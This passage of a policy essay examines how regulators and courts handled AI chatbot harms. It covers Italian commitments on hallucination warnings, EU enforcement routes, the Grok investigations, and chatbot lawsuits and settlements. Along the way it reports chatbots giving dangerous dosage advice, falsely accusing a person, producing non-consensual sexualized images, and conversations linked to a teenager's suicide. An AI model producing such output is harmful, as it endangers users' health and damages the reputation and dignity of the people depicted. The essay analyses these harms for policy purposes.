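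Mistral had carried out almost all of its promises before AGCM accepted them. The decision therefore changed little that was visible to Italian users, but it made the voluntary changes binding. In its commitments form, Mistral presented the offer as a gesture of full cooperation and did not give up its defense.

### Why AGCM thought the promises were enough

In the DeepSeek decision, AGCM (2025) mostly compared the old warning with the new one. The old warning was generic and in English. The new warning is in Italian, includes the word "always" and says explicitly that answers can be inaccurate. Users see it when they sign up and whenever they type a question, and it links to terms that explain the problem in more detail. AGCM concluded that people would be able to make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the chatbot. AGCM (2026) gave nearly the same reasons in the Mistral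 decision.

This reasoning fits the allegation, which was about missing information, not the hallucinations themselves. But AGCM didn't describe any test of whether people notice the banner or check more answers because of it. A permanent warning is easy to ignore once people are used to it. Even someone who reads "check the accuracy of this answer" after asking about a missed dose might well take two tablets without checking.

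Beyond the warnings, DeepSeek promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering out low-quality training data, training the model further on specialized questions and answers, and giving it access to current, authoritative sources. AGCM praised this as an experiment in self-correction but held that the warnings alone were sufficient. PPC Land points out that DeepSeek only has to report that it has taken these measures, not show that its error rate has fallen.

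Measuring a fall would be quite feasible. Suppose 10% of the old model's answers contained a hallucination and 8% of the new model's do. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need roughly

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

questions for each model, where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for those two percentages. Somebody would have to check 6,400 answers, and DeepSeek would have to keep the old model. That is a modest cost for a company that trains its own models, and AGCM could have made it part of the deal.

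### Whether the three cases make a rule

Commentators disagree about what the cases mean for other companies. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* calls the result a "concrete precedent" and concludes that a disclaimer in the terms of service is no longer enough. The lawyers' network GALA is more cautious, saying that the DeepSeek decision doesn't directly impose obligations on other companies but clearly indicates what AGCM wants. ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and “hallucinations”* (2026), from an Italian law firm, concludes from all three cases that how a company communicates the risk matters as well as the risk itself.

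GALA's reading seems the most accurate. The decisions show what is enough to close a case, not what the law requires. Mistral promised neither a special warning on medical answers nor a program of technical work, so AGCM evidently doesn't insist on either. All three companies promised a permanent warning in Italian beside the chat box, so that is the obvious commitment for a fourth company to copy.

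But if the fourth company kept its warning in the terms of service and refused to negotiate, AGCM would have to prove that this was unlawful, and the three earlier cases would help little. The company could make every argument that Mistral made, and no one has yet rejected them. This hardly matters for a line of text under a chat box, because copying the line costs much less than arguing about it. It would matter far more for an expensive safeguard, because a company that doubted the law required the safeguard would have good reason to wait until a regulator opened a case against it too.

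Even the three companies that settled with AGCM didn't get complete certainty, because Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, reserved the right to act on the same evidence. AGCM had asked for AGCom's opinion in each case. AGCom declined to give one, saying that the chatbots work like search engines and that the EU's Digital Services Act made AGCom responsible for the matter. AGCM disagreed, partly because a chatbot that writes a poem or explains Pythagoras' theorem isn't searching for anything.

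### The two routes in EU law

The European Commission can accept binding commitments under Article 71 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and under Article 93 of the AI Act. In both cases it can declare that there are "no further grounds for action". The texts otherwise differ in ways that matter to a developer:

| | DSA, Article 71 | AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
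| Who can offer commitments | Very large online platforms and search engines | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models |
| When | During formal proceedings | During a "structured dialogue", which the Commission may hold before it requests a measure |
| What they must address | Compliance with the DSA | A systemic risk at EU level |
| If the company breaks them | The Commission can reopen the case or impose a fine | Article 93 doesn't specify |
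| Publication | Another article requires it | Article 93 doesn't mention it |

The AI Act's article on fines covers a company that fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested under Article 93, but surprisingly, it doesn't list a broken commitment as a separate ground. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure. It could also formally request the promised measure and fine the company if it refused. A careful regulator would avoid the argument by writing the consequences of a breach into the decision that makes the commitment binding.

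The AI Act route is also narrow, because Article 93(3) covers only measures to reduce systemic risk. The blood-thinner complaint would probably not qualify, since bad advice about one kind of medicine is unlikely to be a systemic risk at EU level. A developer accused of publishing too little about its training data couldn't use this route either.

The Commission doesn't seem to have used either route in a case about an AI model. It has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August, and its first opportunity could come from the formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that it reportedly plans. It has used Article 71 in other cases. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over a TikTok Lite feature that rewarded people for watching videos, because it feared the feature was addictive. TikTok suspended the feature within days but was still free to bring it back. The Commission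 kept the case open until that August, when TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw the feature from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute.

### A general answer after the Irish case

A regulator that gives up a ruling can still ask someone else to answer the legal question. Ireland's data protection regulator did this in 2024, after X had used Europeans' public posts to train Grok:

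- In early August, the regulator asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X.
- On 8 August, X undertook to suspend its use of EU users' posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August.
- On 4 September, X made the undertaking permanent and the court case ended. The regulator announced the same day that it was asking the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion on AI models.
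- On 17 December, the board adopted the opinion.

The undertaking protected the posts but left open whether X had broken the law, and it gave other developers no guidance on their own training data. The board's opinion addressed the general questions. A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and a developer that says its model is anonymous has to show that the chance of getting anyone's data out of it is insignificant. A developer may be able to train on personal data without consent if it needs the data to pursue a legitimate interest and people's rights don't outweigh that interest. Training a model unlawfully can also affect whether the developer may lawfully use it afterwards.

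This took about three and a half months, much less than a contested case and its appeals would have taken. National regulators have to take the opinion seriously, because the board can issue a binding decision if one of them does not follow it.

But the board answered in general terms and left most questions to be assessed case by case. It didn't examine X's conduct, so the people whose posts X had used had no finding that X had wronged them. The Irish regulator returned to the case in April 2025, when it opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok.

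An opinion of this kind would have suited the Italian cases. AGCM could have accepted the three sets of promises, consulted companies outside the cases, and then published guidance on what every chatbot provider must tell its users. The fourth company would then have had firmer guidance than three private agreements can provide.

### The Grok inquiries that stayed open

In January 2026, X announced measures against Grok's sexualized images. They didn't end Ofcom's investigation in Britain, and the European Commission still opened its own on 26 January. An official told reporters that the measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*.

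Later evidence supported that caution. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people on request, even when users said the people hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The Dutch court's ban in March also came after X's fix.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. Even a perfect fix wouldn't have answered that question, because X can no longer assess those risks before launch. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a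 "low risk item". She argues that the Commission should make clear that a platform can't leave an integrated service out of its reports.

In February, Ofcom announced that its own researchers would test X and Grok over the following weeks, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). X therefore knew roughly when the tests would happen, but presumably not which accounts Ofcom would use. Earlier that month, Ofcom had determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, so the British case is about the platform and not the model's developer.

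X's changes have nevertheless removed part of the case. Ofcom found that some accounts that hadn't verified their age could see pornography on X under certain conditions, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it immediately. On 14 October, Ofcom announced that it was therefore not pursuing X's duties to protect children for now and was "making no findings" on them, though it can return to them if new information emerges. Ofcom gave efficiency as its reason, and it is probably right to concentrate on the illegal images. But parents can no longer expect a ruling on whether X broke its duties to children, even though the investigation is officially still open.

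Ofcom has also accepted promises from X on a separate subject, hate and terrorist content. In May, after reviewing how large platforms handle such content, Ofcom (2026) accepted X's commitment to assess reports of it within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% within 48 hours. X has to submit figures every quarter for a year. These promises are much easier to check than DeepSeek's promise of fewer hallucinations, but X could keep them and still leave some reports waiting for days. If it dealt with 85% of reports in ten hours, the other 15% could take an average of 103 hours and X would still meet both targets. The targets also don't cover whether X's decisions are correct. X met them in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom said it was still concerned about how X handles such content.

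Neither Grok investigation seems to have produced even a provisional finding yet. In October, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided. The Commission can accept remedies, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* (2026), so X could also offer commitments in that case.

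### What a finding costs and what it is worth

AGCM closed the DeepSeek and Mistral cases in about eight and a half months each and the Nova AI case in just under eleven. A contested case at the European Commission takes far longer. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against Meta that cover scam advertisements, and it reached preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). Meta can still reply before a final decision. At that pace, the Commission would reach preliminary findings about Grok in late summer 2028.

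A final decision may not end the dispute either. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X over its blue checkmarks and other breaches, followed a two-year investigation. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A company has much less reason to go to court over commitments it wrote itself.

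People seeking compensation lose most when a regulator accepts commitments instead of making a finding. Under EU rules on collective consumer lawsuits, a group seeking compensation can use a final decision that a company broke the law as evidence about the same practice. The DSA goes further by barring national courts from contradicting a Commission decision on the same matter. A finding that X had failed in its duties over Grok would spare claimants from proving that failure, but they would still have to show harm and a right to compensation.

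A claimant who sues after a commitments decision has to prove the breach nearly from scratch. In a dispute between the Spanish filling station business Gasorba and the oil company Repsol, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a commitments decision under competition law doesn't prevent a national court from finding a breach. It also held that the national court should treat the regulator's preliminary assessment as an indication that the company broke the rules. If courts took the same approach to consumer law, someone suing DeepSeek would still find little to use in AGCM's decision. The allegation takes up one paragraph, and the closest thing to a criticism is a remark that the old warning was generic and in English.

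That trade-off seems acceptable in the Italian cases. The main remedy was a better warning, which users got sooner, and few people could have proved that a missing banner caused them a loss. AGCM could also spend its time on other cases. The decisions would have been better with a short statement of agreed facts, such as how many Italians used each chatbot before the warnings changed. The companies could have agreed to that without admitting a breach.

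Grok is a much worse candidate for commitments. The harm was severe, many of the people in the images can be identified, and the central question is what X did before launch. The Commission should refuse any commitments from X that would cover the whole case, but it can accept commitments on some parts of a case and rule on others. In June 2025 it accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress on several issues and, on the same day, preliminarily found that AliExpress had breached its duties over illegal products. It could likewise make X's safeguards on Grok binding now and still decide whether X should have foreseen the danger.

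## Private settlements and the rulings they prevent

A regulator that accepts commitments usually publishes them, but a developer that settles with the person who complained may publish nothing. A settlement can also end a claim for damages, which patching the model can't do. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled some of the first American lawsuits about chatbots and teenage suicide, before any appeals court had considered them.

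### The first Character.AI case

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had long conversations with one based on a Game of Thrones character before he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued over his death that October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). She sued the company, its two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the app.

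The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly because they thought the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. On 21 May 2025 she let most of the claims proceed. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, goes through the ruling claim by claim. Two parts of it mattered to every chatbot developer:

- **Is a chatbot a product?** Conway held that the app was one, so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions" within it. This matters because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. A claim about missing age checks would fit easily, but a claim about the content of one message might not.
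- **Is its output protected speech?** Conway was "not prepared" to say so "at this stage", as Cheddar reported. She did find that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

Neither answer was final, because a judge at this stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a free-market think tank, argued that Conway had got the speech question wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from a free speech group, called her speech analysis "cursory" and explained that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The defendants asked for permission to appeal early, but Conway refused on 15 July, so an appeals court would probably have heard the case only after a trial.

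Character.AI kept changing its product in the meantime. It announced guardrails for children and suicide prevention resources on the day Garcia sued. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step it called "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). This was a much bigger change than a filter and probably protected more teenagers than a verdict for one family would have. But it did nothing for the families already in court, whose claims for damages continued.

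On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that the two sides had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). Conway dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen it. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms weren't available. A legal news site that Rinkerman quotes says the companies committed to new safety features for minors, but outsiders can't check those commitments without seeing the terms. The Colorado case was still on the court's docket in mid-April.

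The families gave up the chance of a verdict on whether the app's design contributed to the deaths, and on what the companies knew. The settlement also ended the defendants' chance to have an appeals court overturn Conway's ruling. US courts rarely erase a ruling just because the parties have settled, so it stays in the law reports, and lawyers in later chatbot cases cite it. This settlement therefore left a fairly good precedent for claimants in place, although critics of settlements usually complain that claimants lose one.

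### Whether later cases have answered the questions

No appeals court seems to have decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech. Several trial courts could get there:

- In California, Judge Stephen Murphy's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped at least nine suits against OpenAI so that one court can manage them. The families rely on product liability and negligence, according to the National Law Review.
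- In a federal case about a man who killed his mother, a judge refused in April to pause the suit while a similar one continued in state court, as Courthouse News reported. The decision was about scheduling and didn't touch either question.
- In Florida, Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May over the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October Joshi was still arguing that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

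Even the fastest of these cases could be years from an appeal. In August, days before a trial was due to begin, a federal appeals court ruled that it couldn't yet hear Meta's appeal in a group of social media addiction cases (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Meta relied on Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, but the court held that the law provides a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. If courts treat chatbot developers the same way, a developer that wants an appeals court ruling will usually have to go through a trial first, and it can settle at any point along the way.

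Private settlements don't bind states, which can bring their own cases, and an attorney general who wants a public ruling is harder to settle with than a family that needs money. Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after the families' settlements became public. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. In June, Florida sued OpenAI, claiming, among other things, that ChatGPT's design is defective.

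Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, citing high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A bankruptcy filing normally freezes private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a case that enforces its consumer protection laws, but it can't simply collect any money it is awarded. Kentucky may therefore still get a ruling, but the company may have little left to pay a penalty.

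### Robby Starbuck and Meta

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that he had discovered the claims the previous August. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologized publicly and admitted that the company's first fix had not dealt with the underlying problem.

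Meta and Robby Starbuck settled in August 2025. Meta made Starbuck an adviser on political bias in its AI systems, and they issued a joint statement, according to Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* adds that he would help reduce hallucinations. Starbuck had asked for more than $5 million, and neither side disclosed whether Meta paid him anything (Eulerpool's *Meta agrees with Robby Starbuck on collaboration for politically neutral AI* (2025)).

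The case could have tested whether a developer is liable if its chatbot keeps repeating an invented accusation after the victim complains. That May, a Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI on a weaker claim. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist didn't believe it and never published it. Starbuck's claim was stronger because he alleged that the false statements had continued for months after he told Meta about them. Meta settled before any court ruled on it, and Starbuck got a consulting job with the company. OpenAI and Meta acted separately, so the two cases don't prove a strategy, but they match a pattern that a law professor had predicted half a century earlier.

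### Galanter's repeat players

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Marc Galanter divided the parties who use courts into *one-shotters*, who go once or very rarely, and *repeat players*, who go often. Someone injured in a car crash is usually a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player.

A one-shotter mostly wants to do well in the current case, while a repeat player also cares how the outcome will affect later cases, so it can afford to lose money on one to get a better rule for the others. Galanter expected repeat players to settle the cases likely to set unfavorable precedents and to fight the ones likely to set favorable precedents. The one-shotter has little reason to refuse a settlement, since a precedent is worth nothing to someone who never expects to sue again. The published rulings could then come to favor repeat players even if every judge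 was fair.

### What a developer would pay to avoid a ruling

Suppose the patient in the blood-thinner case sues, and 50 other patients have similar claims they haven't brought. The developer has a 40% chance of losing the first case. If it loses, it must pay $5 million, and each later claim will cost it $1 million more because those patients can point to the ruling. A trial costs each side $0.5 million.

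The patient can expect 0.4 × $5m − $0.5m = $1.5 million from a trial, so any offer above that is worth taking. The developer's expected cost is much higher:

(0.4 × $5m) + $0.5m + (0.4 × 50 × $1m) = $22.5 million

Of that, $20 million has nothing to do with this patient. Any settlement between $1.5 million and $22.5 million would leave both sides better off than a trial. Without the later claims, the developer would pay no more than $2.5 million.

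A win might also save the developer money on later claims. If it saved $0.5 million on each, the expected benefit of a trial would be 0.6 × 50 × $0.5m = $15 million, and the most the developer would pay to settle would fall to $7.5 million. It would still settle, but it would not if its case were strong enough. If *p* is its chance of losing, the least the patient would accept, in millions of dollars, is 5*p* − 0.5, and the most the developer would pay is 80*p* − 24.5.

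| Developer's chance of losing | Least the patient would accept | Most the developer would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.5m | −$8.5m | Trial |
| 30% | $1.0m | −$0.5m | Trial |
| 40% | $1.5m | $7.5m | Settlement |
| 70% | $3.0m | $31.5m | Settlement |

A negative maximum means the developer would prefer a trial even if the patient offered to drop the case for nothing. The two formulas cross at 32%, so the developer goes to trial below that figure and settles above it.

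Galanter's pattern appears only if winning would also help the developer in later cases. If a loss would hurt the developer in those cases but a win wouldn't help, its maximum is 55*p* + 0.5, which is always above the patient's minimum. The developer would then settle every case, including those it would probably win.

Private settlements could badly distort the law if developers settle the cases they are more likely to lose. Suppose they have a 20% chance of losing each case in one half and a 70% chance of losing each case in the other. If every case went to trial, they would lose 45% of them. If they settle the half they are more likely to lose, they would lose only 20% of the cases that judges decide, and someone reading the rulings would conclude that these claims are mostly weak.

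The Character.AI cases fit the model reasonably well. The defendants first asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case, which would have given them a useful precedent. They settled after the judge refused and also turned down an early appeal, so their chance of losing must have looked higher. But Character.AI also had simpler reasons to settle: it was short of money and paying lawyers in several states. It may not have been able to afford $22.5 million to protect itself from future claims, though Google presumably could.

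### What economists have found

Economists have reached similar results with more careful models. Paul Rubin argued in 1977 that if only one side of a recurring dispute cares about precedent, the law will shift in that side's favor, because that side keeps litigating the rules it dislikes and leaves alone the ones it likes. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein showed that when one side has more at stake, it should win more than half of the cases that reach judgment.

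These models assume that claimants are one-shotters, which isn't always true. Galanter noted that lawyers can be repeat players even when their clients aren't. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families suing Character.AI, has other clients who would benefit from a good precedent. But it has to follow each family's wishes, so it can't turn down a good offer to help another client. Some claimants also want a ruling for its own sake. If the patient in the example valued a public judgment at more than $6 million, the $7.5 million offer wouldn't be enough.

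The model also leaves out any effect of a settlement on the later claims. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that Conway's ruling would lead lawyers to bring more cases, and news of a large settlement could do the same. If that news added $0.2 million to the cost of each of the 50 later claims, or $10 million in total, the developer's maximum would fall from $7.5 million to −$2.5 million and it would go to trial. If it could keep the settlement secret, it would settle as before.

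The first claimant can therefore demand payment for staying silent. Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum analyzed this kind of bargain in *Hush Money* (1999). It harms later claimants, who may not learn that they have a case. In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), the two economists found that a company that settles confidentially will on average sell less safe products than one committed to openness. Customers may also buy less from a company they suspect of hiding problems. Daughety and Reinganum concluded that a company could even prefer openness if an outsider could cheaply verify it.

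### Against settlement, and for it

Owen Fiss made the best-known argument against encouraging settlements in *Against Settlement* (1984). He called settlement "a capitulation to the conditions of mass society" and compared it to plea bargaining. Part of his argument is that a poorer claimant may settle because they can't find out what the case is worth, need the money immediately, or can't pay for a trial. Such a settlement reflects the parties' resources more than the merits of the case.

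He also believes that courts exist for justice and not just for peace. Judges are supposed to explain the values in the law and apply them to the world, and they can't do this if the parties settle before a ruling.

Carrie Menkel-Meadow replied in a 1995 article, *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, which defended settlement in some cases, partly because the people in a dispute are entitled to decide how it ends. They may want things a court can't order, such as an apology or a changed product. Her argument seems especially convincing when the claimant is a bereaved parent. Garcia had no duty to give other people a precedent by going through a trial, which would have required her to revisit her son's last messages in front of a jury and the press, and then perhaps to wait for an appeal.

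Settling quickly also mattered more than the parties could have known. Garcia's case settled in under 15 months. If it had taken 30.7 months, as is typical of federal cases that end during trial, it would have lasted until about May 2027, seven months after Character.AI went bankrupt. The company is trying to sell "all or substantially all" of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A family that won a judgment against it now would probably have to wait with its other creditors and might recover only part of the award, unless Google was also liable.

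Menkel-Meadow's reply is persuasive as a defense of the families. It is less persuasive as a defense of the developers, because a family's right to end its own case doesn't require keeping what it learned about the product secret. Whether that information stays secret depends largely on the detailed terms of the settlement.

### Silence and no admission

A *confidentiality clause* usually forbids both sides from disclosing the amount paid and often the other terms. Some clauses also cover the facts of the dispute or require the claimant to return the company's documents. A claimant who breaches the clause can lose part of the payment. Documents already in the public court file normally stay there. In September 2025, for example, Garcia (2025) attached her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss as exhibits to her Senate testimony. But internal records that a company hands over during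 a lawsuit often stay confidential under a court order until someone uses them at trial.

A *no-admission clause*, like the one in the Concord agreement, states that the company isn't accepting fault by paying. It does almost no harm to a claimant, because Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already prevents later claimants from using a settlement to prove that the company was liable. A payment alone also shows little about fault, since companies settle cases they could win to save legal fees. A confidentiality clause that covers the facts does much more harm, because the next patient who gets a bad dosage answer would have to uncover those facts again.

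### Disputes that never reach a court

Developers can prevent a public ruling before a dispute begins by putting an *arbitration clause* in their terms of service. Users who accept it agree to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a judge, and they usually also give up the right to sue as a group. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included such a clause and given users 30 days to opt out.

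An arbitrator can order a company to pay, and may be faster and cheaper than a court. But the hearing is private, the decision sets no precedent, and there is almost no appeal, so a developer that loses can pay one user without affecting the next 50 cases. In the example, arbitration removes most of the $20 million without the developer having to offer the patient anything extra.

At the Senate hearing where Garcia testified, another mother said Character.AI had forced her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15, and had claimed its liability was limited to $100. The company denied claiming such a limit. In most states, minors can cancel contracts they have signed, so clauses like this are open to challenge in cases involving minors, which have caused the most concern about chatbots.

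Arbitration clauses also don't bind everyone. Joshi's husband wasn't using ChatGPT when he was shot, so its terms probably couldn't send his family's claim to arbitration. A company may not be able to rely on such a clause even against ChatGPT users. In September a federal judge refused to let Microsoft move some users' claims against it to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

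### Laws against secret settlements

Florida, where Garcia sued, has one of the strongest laws against secrecy. Its Sunshine in Litigation Act voids any contract term that hides a "public hazard", or information that would help people protect themselves from one. The act defines a hazard as something, including a product, that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". Journalists can challenge such a term in court.

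That wording gives a developer another use for a patch. Character.AI could argue that its app is no longer likely to injure teenagers now that they can't have open-ended conversations with it, so the law doesn't apply to what it did before. A court might reject this argument, particularly if teenagers can easily get around the age checks. Accepting it would be a bad result, since information about the old version could still help parents whose children had used it and warn people about rival products with the same design.

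Opponents of these laws say that companies will settle less if they can't buy silence. The numerical example above partly supports them, because publicity turned a settlement into a trial. In 2002 the federal court in South Carolina stopped sealing settlements filed with it, and Joseph Anderson, the judge who had promoted the rule, later reported that it had not led to more trials. This is limited evidence, because most settlements are private contracts that nobody files with a court, so lawyers could easily avoid the rule.

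Texas has a more promising compromise. Its Rule 76a, which applies in state courts, presumes that the public can see a settlement that restricts information about a probable danger to health or safety, even if nobody has filed it with the court. The rule doesn't cover the amount paid, so the patient in the blood-thinner case could keep the payment private, as claimants often want. The developer would find it much harder to keep secret that its chatbot had told people to double their dose.

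## Comparing the harm an early fix prevents with the value of a ruling

Rules like the one in Texas can keep a danger public after a private settlement, but they don't replace the ruling that the settlement prevented. How much that loss matters depends on how many people a ruling would have protected, compared with how many the developer protects by acting early. A rough calculation for the blood-thinner case, using only illustrative numbers, shows what affects this comparison.

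Suppose 100 people a month come to harm by following the chatbot's dosage advice, the developer's fix would prevent 80% of these incidents, and a ruling is 18 months away. By fixing the chatbot now instead of waiting for the ruling, the developer prevents

0.8 × 100 × 18 = 1,440 incidents.

Suppose also that four other developers have chatbots with the same fault, each causing 30 incidents a month, and that a ruling would make them correct it two years sooner than they otherwise would. The ruling might never come, or the other developers might ignore it, so give it a 0.5 chance of being made and followed. On average, it prevents

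30 × 4 × 24 × 0.5 = 1,440 incidents.

### What tips the balance

With these numbers the two totals are equal, so changing any one input tips the balance:

| Change to one input | Early fix prevents | Ruling prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fix prevents 30% of incidents, not 80% | 540 | 1,440 |
| 10 incidents a month, not 100 | 144 | 1,440 |
| Ruling takes 6 months, not 18 | 480 | 1,440 |
| Ruling takes 30 months | 2,400 | 1,440 |
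| One other developer has the fault, not four | 1,440 | 360 |
| Each other developer causes 60 incidents a month, not 30 | 1,440 | 2,880 |
| Chance of a useful ruling is 0.05, not 0.5 | 1,440 | 144 |

The chance of a useful ruling probably matters most, because it varies widely between disputes. Fewer than 1% of US federal civil cases end during trial, and at a 1% chance the ruling would prevent only about 29 incidents. Even allowing for rulings without a trial, the early fix would prevent far more. If a regulator has already opened a formal case, a chance of 0.5 may be too low.

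The benefits of the fix are also more certain. The people it protects are using the chatbot now, whereas any estimate of the ruling's value depends on a guess about what four other companies would do. That is a good reason for the developer to fix the chatbot this week, but not for the regulator to close the case.

### Fixing first and ruling later

The developer has to choose between the two totals only if the fix ends the review. If the developer fixes the chatbot in the first week and the regulator continues its review, the fix and the ruling together prevent 2,880 incidents. Even if the fix made the regulator less interested and halved the chance of a useful ruling, the total would be 1,440 + 720 = 2,160, which is 50% more than the fix alone. The developer would have to save the old version before fixing it, so that the regulator could still examine it.

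Meta's Oversight Board similarly kept the breast cancer case after the post was back online, partly for the sake of other users.

Continuing a review after a fix takes investigators' time, and they may do more good by moving to a case where they could stop a fault that is hurting people today. Ofcom gave efficiency as its reason for not pursuing the part of the X investigation that concerned a problem X had already fixed. But limited staff time is a reason to choose every case carefully, whether or not the company has fixed anything.

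### Whether voluntary action displaces public rules

An early fix might also make a public rule less likely, because people may conclude that the companies are already dealing with the problem. Economists and political scientists have studied this mostly in environmental policy.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled firms that improve just enough to forestall regulation. The firms first decide how much to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether to organize politically, which takes time and money. If consumers organize, the government sets a rule under pressure from both groups.

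For example, suppose a strict rule would be worth 100 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 40. If the firms do nothing, consumers campaign and end up 60 better off. If the firms voluntarily make improvements worth 60, the rule would add only 40 more, which is what the campaign would cost, so consumers have no reason to start one. They are 60 better off either way, and the firms avoid the stricter rule and the expense of lobbying against it. Maxwell and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, self-regulation like this leaves nobody worse off than a political fight would, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

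However, firms can offer less if organizing is harder. If the campaign cost 90, improvements worth 10 would be enough to prevent it. This reasoning holds only if consumers can see what the firms have done and know roughly what a rule would give them, and if the improvements last. A quiet patch meets none of these conditions. The patients who received bad dosage advice don't know about one another, they can't tell how well the patch works, and an engineer could remove it later. The comparison also leaves out the value of the facts an investigation would uncover.

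Maxwell and colleagues supported the model with data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups. If AI developers behave similarly, they fix problems early partly because an outside body might act, and they would have less reason to do so if a fix always led that body to drop the case.

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) added boycotts to a model of this kind. When a regulator is present, firms regulate themselves to pre-empt public regulation, and activists keep boycotts going to make it more likely. Self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Firms may also have a more immediate motive to regulate themselves, since Innes and Sam (2008) point out that voluntary pollution cuts may lead the authorities to inspect a company less often.

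The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The researchers described voluntary environmental programs to voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the bird conservation group Audubon. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, especially if every company in the industry had joined.

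Later researchers found smaller effects or none. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people in the United States. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle deposit laws. The second was about insecticides that harm bees, the topic on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect. Reading about Walmart's voluntary efforts raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants thought that the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with lower support, but also that Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with higher support.

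Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test, in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100.

Swiss studies are mixed:

- Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people about companies' conduct in other countries. About 60% supported state intervention to begin with. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but substantially only if it was credible.
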